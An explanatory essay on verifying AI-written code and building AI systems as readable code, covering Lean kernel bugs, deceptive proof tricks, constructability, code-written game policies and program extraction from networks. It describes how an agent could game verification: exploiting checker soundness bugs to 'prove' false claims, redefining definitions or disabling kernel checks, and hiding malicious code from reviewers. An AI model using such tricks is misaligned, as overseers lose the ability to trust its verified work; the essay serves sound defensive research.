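In July 2026, the developers of Lean fixed two serious bugs in its kernel within a week. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use this bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect the usual way of checking proofs from untrusted sources.

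The second bug was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and otherwise tripling it and adding 1, always leads to 1. The proof had no gaps that Lean could detect, but it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain data types. According to de Moura's postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False three days later, and the developers produced a fix within an hour of his report. Every statement follows from False, so an agent could have used this bug to "prove" that the faulty copying loop never crashes.

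The standard defence is to check the proof again with an independently written checker, since a second team is unlikely to make the same mistake. But Openwall (2026) reports that nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, also accepted Kumar's proof. According to release notes from Lean (2026), nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the proof also exploited a separate bug in nanoda. Independent checkers therefore protect well against accidents but less well against a person or agent looking for flaws in both. De Moura expects more such cases, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

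Claude's library proofs use Rocq, so Lean's bugs don't affect them. Rocq's kernel could have its own bugs, but Claude had to fix hundreds of software bugs, which would have been unnecessary if it could prove false statements. This makes routine cheating unlikely, though a few of the 239 proofs could still be bad.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can also mislead when the checker works correctly. For *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote one honest Lean file and six deceptive ones, and all seven built successfully. Five of the deceptive files seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the sixth seems to prove that 1 is prime.

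| Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Add "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom | A list of the axioms the proof uses |
| Leave the proof unfinished, with a placeholder | A build warning and the same list |
| Use a number system that contains only 0 | Reading the statement |
| Redefine + so that it adds an extra 1 | Reading the definitions |
| Define "prime" without requiring at least 2 | Reading the definition |
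| Switch off the kernel's check | Running the stored proof through a checker again |

Software can expose the added axiom, the placeholder and the missing kernel check. The other three files contain valid proofs of true statements, so no checker will reject them. A verified program can have the same problem if the agent that writes its proof also controls the definitions. For example, the agent could define a "normal exit" to include crashes. Lenat had a similar problem with Eurisko and solved it by putting some code where the rest of the system couldn't change it.

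In Lean, a tool called a comparator checks that a machine has proved exactly the theorem a person specified in a trusted statement. When Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a comparator confirmed that the statement it proved matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A comparator can miss some kernel bugs, so Lean's developers recommend also using an external checker.

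The trusted statement still has to be right. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because it lets all the numbers be 0. That mistake is fairly harmless because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a machine can prove it. Xena also reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean could easily have assumed so.

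Reading the statement can take a lot of work. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. For the 123 libraries, much of this reading needs doing only once because the proofs share a model of the processor and of Linux, but a mistake in that model could undermine all 239 theorems.

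## Constructability: building an AI system as readable code

The proofs that Claude wrote are about programs, but the most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody chose individually. In *From Deep Learning to Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) proposed replacing such networks with ordinary code that language models write and people can read. They called this constructability, or "AI safety via pull request".

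The process starts with a simple program. When the program makes a mistake, a language model proposes a change to its code, and people and other models review and test the change before accepting it. Training a neural network to avoid the same mistake would instead slightly change a huge number of weights. If a program that ranks job applicants penalizes women, a reviewer could find the rule responsible, look up which change introduced it, and delete the rule without retraining anything. Early versions could still use small networks for narrow tasks.

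The model that writes the code would be a neural network that nobody can fully trust, so Segerie and Gédéon would confine it to a laboratory and release only code that had passed review. The released programs would be narrow, such as a household robot's program with one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog, and they would not keep learning. Segerie and Gédéon wanted transparency rather than proof because they expected readable code to be orders of magnitude easier to produce than proofs about it.

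### The Stockfish precedent

Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any human. Its developers have an automatic system for testing proposed changes. Between versions 1.0 and 10, its Elo rating rose from 2748 to 3528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines, according to Segerie and Gédéon. A player rated 780 points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−780/400)) ≈ 0.99

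points per game, so the later version should win almost every time. This is good evidence that a readable program can improve for years without becoming a heap of special cases.

But in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and they later removed the handwritten evaluation. The search through possible moves is still ordinary code, so Stockfish is now a hybrid. Segerie and Gédéon accept hybrids as a first step, but they want code to replace the networks over time. Stockfish moved in the opposite direction, even though chess should favour their approach, since it has exact rules and a program can play thousands of test games.

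Their other precedents include the autopilot for the moon landing, early face detectors and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 after about 15 people worked on it for five years. They admit that people never solved Go or the recognition of everyday photographs this way, but answer that people write code slowly and future models could put in far more work. They cite a forecast that copies of a 2030 model could do 1.8 million years of human work, about three times what they estimate Google's entire codebase took. More labour helps only if a readable program for the task exists, which they call the crux.

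### A flower recogniser made of small networks

Segerie and Gédéon tried the idea on one class of photographs from the ImageNet test, mostly of daisies. They divided a flower into a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head into petals and a central disc. Segment Anything, a large neural network, cut each photograph into pieces. Segerie and Gédéon then sorted the pieces into petals, leaves and so on by hand, because the language models they had hoped to use were too unreliable.

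They then trained a network with 960 weights for each of the four basic parts. Each network was right about 90% of the time. A network with 25 weights combined petals and discs into flower heads with 85% accuracy, and another 25 weights combined the head, leaf and stem into a final answer.

The whole system was 76% accurate on a set with equal numbers of flowers and other images, where guessing would give 50%. A single ordinary network with about 1,000 weights reached 92%. The constructed system made three times as many mistakes with nearly four times as many weights, not counting those in Segment Anything.

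Swapping in a petal network from a different training run caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, which suggests that the parts were fairly independent. But the labels on the parts could be misleading. In the discussion on Manifund's *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, Gédéon wrote that one part had at first learned the wrong task and that the layer above it had adapted. The overall score therefore isn't enough to tell whether the "petal" network detects petals.

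A prototype for one class can show that this kind of assembly is possible for an object with a few distinctive parts, but not whether the method would separate daisies from similar flowers or how large the hierarchy would become for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The prototype also didn't test the central idea, because every part was still a network and no model improved the system through reviewed changes to its code.

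Segerie and Gédéon asked for money to extend the work to five random classes and to replace more layers with code, but Manifund lists the request as unfunded. They have since presented constructability in a seminar talk, but do not seem to have published results from a larger version.

### Game-playing policies written as code

Other researchers have since shown that coding agents can write an agent's policy directly as code. In 2025, *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* had a language model write and refine Python policies for three Atari games. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 to write and refine policies, and banned neural networks from them.

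In the game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. One early program predicted where the ball would land but scored only 387, because the ball settled into a loop that hit no bricks. Codex inspected the replay and added a rule that shifts the paddle away from the predicted landing point when the score has not changed for a while. That raised the score to 507. A rule for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and reducing the shift late in the game raised it to 864, the maximum.

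Across 57 Atari games, the programs had a median score of 0.83, where 1 is human level. Two versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, had medians of 0.80 and 0.98. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-term planning, the best program scored 400 by replaying a fixed route of 86 steps. Such a program is readable but contains no general strategy.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave Codex with GPT-6 Astra the source code of each simulated environment. Codex's policies beat reinforcement-learning methods that build no model of the environment in 15 of 16 tasks. In a game where an agent has to find a key and open a door, Codex needed 1,789 steps of practice to reach 80% success, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a neural method that learns a model of its environment. DreamerV3 did better at controlling a two-legged walker.

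The agent did not depend heavily on seeing the source code. When Zhang and colleagues withheld it, Codex still beat the same methods on the same 15 tasks, though its walker became less reliable. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen these popular benchmarks, or strategies for them, during training.

In another set of tests, Codex could study recorded attempts and the source code but could not try out its policies. The table compares its average score with that of the best method trained on the same recordings.

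| Tasks | Generated code | Best trained method |
|---|---|---|
| Steering through simple mazes | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through mazes | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen tasks | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Running and hopping | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Using a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

Code did best on tasks that break into clear steps and worst on tasks that need precise movement. Codex had access to the source code, while the trained methods had only the recordings, which may explain some of the difference in the first three rows.

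Some of these policies are easy to follow. In a StarCraft battle, a ranged unit retreats when the nearest enemy swordsman comes within 2.8 map units, or 5.7 just after the unit has fired. Others are code but hard to follow. For a running task, Codex fitted a statistical model to 10,000 recorded steps, and reading the resulting program would not explain the runner's movements much better than reading a small network's weights.

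The policies were also editable, as Segerie and Gédéon had hoped, though a change that looks sensible to a reader can still make a program worse. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the agent's field of view in the key-and-door game, the original program's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Codex restored it to 100% with one revision, made without running the code. In a StarCraft battle with a wider view, the same kind of revision lowered the win rate from 98% to 71%.

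Results have been similar on engineering problems. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had agents write readable controllers for simulated flows of liquid and gas. The controllers matched or beat the best neural policy on 10 of 13 benchmarks with the same amount of simulation. Code can also be much cheaper to run. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete Python policies for 16 text games. Running the policies cost almost nothing, while testing GPT-5.2 on the same games cost about $640.

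Together, these experiments show that readable policies can compete with neural ones on many tasks. But agents wrote and revised most of the readable policies without human review, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people could catch a dangerous rule.

### World models written as code

A language model can also write a world model, a program that predicts what each action will do. A planner uses the program to compare possible moves. People can read the program, but they may overlook what it leaves out.

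In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had GPT-5.4 models write the rules of small games as Python and accepted a program once it predicted every move in a sample of random games. One game had a tiebreak based on the pieces left at the move limit, which decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. A program without the tiebreak could still pass the check. In 4,800 games, a planner using such a program scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for one using the complete rules.

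If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N such games all miss it is

(1 − r)^N.

If a rule comes up in 2.5% of games, a check on 20 games misses it 60% of the time, and a check on 100 games misses it 8% of the time. Catching rarer rules takes many more games. Showing the language model more examples did not help, because it translated the rules it was given but failed to infer the missing one. Aguilar Martín recommends completing the written rules and testing models in the situations that a skilled player would reach.

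### Asking for small programs that people can verify

A different approach is to ask a powerful but untrusted AI for a small specialised program instead of a direct answer. For example, people could ask for a chess program rather than a single move. The AI could give a clever argument for a bad move, but people can test a program in thousands of games and inspect how it works.

People would choose these programs because they are easy to verify, even if they were slower or less capable. A general method is easier to trust than a collection of exceptions. For example, a calculator with special code for 237 + 418 should look suspicious, because ordinary addition already covers that case. People could also have separate systems implement the same description and compare the results. This would make it harder for one system to hide something, unless the systems all miss the same problem.

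The method suits chess and arithmetic because people can check the results. It is much less clear how to verify a program that predicts how someone will react to an argument, since a hidden flaw might affect only a few unusual cases.

### Extracting a program from a trained network

If a neural network has already learned a task, it may be possible to extract a program from it instead of writing one. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that does this automatically for small recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and keep numbers in memory between items.

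MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. Next it checks whether the numbers in the network's memory form tight clusters, each of which may stand for a whole number or a combination of bits. If they do, MIPS can list the next memory state for each combination of memory state and input, then search for a short formula that fits the list.

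For a network that adds two binary numbers, the memory formed four clusters, which represent two bits. One is the current digit of the answer, and the other is the carry. With clearer variable names, the central part of the extracted program is:

```python
digit = carry ^ c ^ d      # c and d are the two input bits
carry = carry + c + d > 1
```

The ^ operator returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program uses the column addition method that children learn. Michaud and colleagues proved in Dafny that it correctly adds any two binary numbers, not just those in the test set, though people had to set up the proof by hand.

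MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, inferring each program from examples, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Newer language models would probably do much better. MIPS is attractive mainly because it recovers what a particular network does, while a language model writes a new program that may work differently.

The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, such as adding the last few numbers in a list. Even on these tasks, MIPS failed when a network's memory was noisy or varied continuously instead of forming clusters. Extracting a program from a language model with billions of weights would be far harder, and such a model may not contain a compact program.

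### Whether perception has a readable program

Recognising a daisy may require thousands of weak clues about colour, shape and lighting, with no short rule for combining them. Weng, whose programs did well at Atari, cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a neural network. Atari's screens are much easier to interpret because a program can find the ball by its colour.

*Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding test. Coding agents wrote programs to outline organs, tumours and blood vessels in medical images. The researchers scored the programs by how well their outlines overlapped with the correct ones, and compared them with nnU-Net, a widely used neural system. On nine tasks with two-dimensional images, the best programs without neural networks averaged 82% of nnU-Net's score. When the agents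 could also train networks, the best programs reached 99%.

Scores varied widely between tasks around this average. On one ultrasound task, code without networks scored 0.749 and nnU-Net 0.719. On another, involving masses in the heart, the scores were 0.483 and 0.804. On four tasks with three-dimensional scans, programs without networks reached 88% of nnU-Net's score and those with networks only 85%, probably because the agents had to train their networks on an ordinary processor within eight hours.

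Code can do some useful perception, but neural networks usually do it better, so a hybrid is the more realistic form of constructability for now. For example, the system in *Code World Model* (2026) keeps the rules of a simulated world in code and uses a neural network to produce the images. People could review the rules in such a system, but they would still have to test the network.

### When readable lines make an unreadable program

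Even if code can do everything a network does, there may be too much of it to understand. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that a person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, that comes to 100 million lines, about the size of macOS. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read all of it once.

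Length isn't the only difficulty. MIPS produced two programs that add the last five numbers in a list. One remembers five numbers and adds them. The other, from before MIPS simplified the network, starts with values such as 198 and 483 and contains lines like this:

```python
next_a = -b + c + 190
```

Each line is simple arithmetic, but it is very hard to see what the lines do together. Weng makes a similar point about larger systems. A 500-line policy with separate modules and good tests can be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another. Agents that only add rules will eventually produce code they can't maintain, so they also need to simplify it regularly.

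Reviewing each change separately helps because nobody has to read the whole program at once. Segerie and Gédéon would also have models review the code and write extensive tests. Their example of extensive testing is the database SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. But two changes that each look harmless can cause trouble together, and a reviewer who sees them a year apart may miss the problem.

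This matters most if the model writing the code is trying to deceive its reviewers. A commenter on Segerie and Gédéon's post pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent or seems to contain an ordinary mistake. Guarding fully against such code would mean catching every bug. A strict coding style would leave fewer places to hide something, but Segerie and Gédéon mostly set the problem aside, assuming this kind of deception is less of a concern than many people think.

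### Properties that nobody has specified

Proofs could catch what reviewers miss, but they need a specification, and nobody has an agreed one for "does no harm". Even a narrower aim such as fairness is difficult. For the program that ranks job applicants, let x be an application and x′ the same application with the applicant's sex changed. One might require that

∀x score(x) = score(x′).

A program can meet this condition and still mark down applicants for career breaks, which are more common among women. A reviewer could find that rule in readable code, but an employer might defend it as a measure of recent experience. The specification is hard to write because people disagree about what is fair.

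Constructability avoids some of this difficulty because reviewers can judge individual rules without first defining fairness, though the result then depends on their judgement. People can still prove narrower properties, for example that a robot's arm never presses harder than a fixed limit. This would rule out one kind of injury, but the robot could still hurt someone by leaving a knife on the floor.

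### Software that improves itself

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that nobody can fully verify self-improving software. One reason is that any verifier, whether a program or a person, can make mistakes, so it needs another verifier, and so on without end. Another is that the software keeps changing, so a proof about one version may not apply to the next.

Checking every change before it takes effect addresses the second reason, much as a proof for each new rule could have protected Eurisko's credit records. If the first version meets the specification and every accepted change provably preserves this, all later versions meet it too. Constructability already requires reviewing each change, although human review is weaker than a proof.

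The argument fails if a change can alter the checker. A proof that a new checker accepts only true statements would have to rely on some logic, and Gödel showed that no consistent logic capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The simplest remedy is to prevent the system from modifying the checker, as Lenat did with Eurisko's protected code. That checker must itself be trusted, so Yampolskiy is right that verification is never complete. But a small checker that many people have examined leaves much less to trust than a large system that rewrites itself.

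The specification may be a bigger problem, because it has to remain adequate as the system becomes more capable. A rule that limits the force of a robot's arm may be enough while the robot only loads a dishwasher. If an update lets the robot order supplies online, it could spend its owner's savings even though every version obeys the rule.
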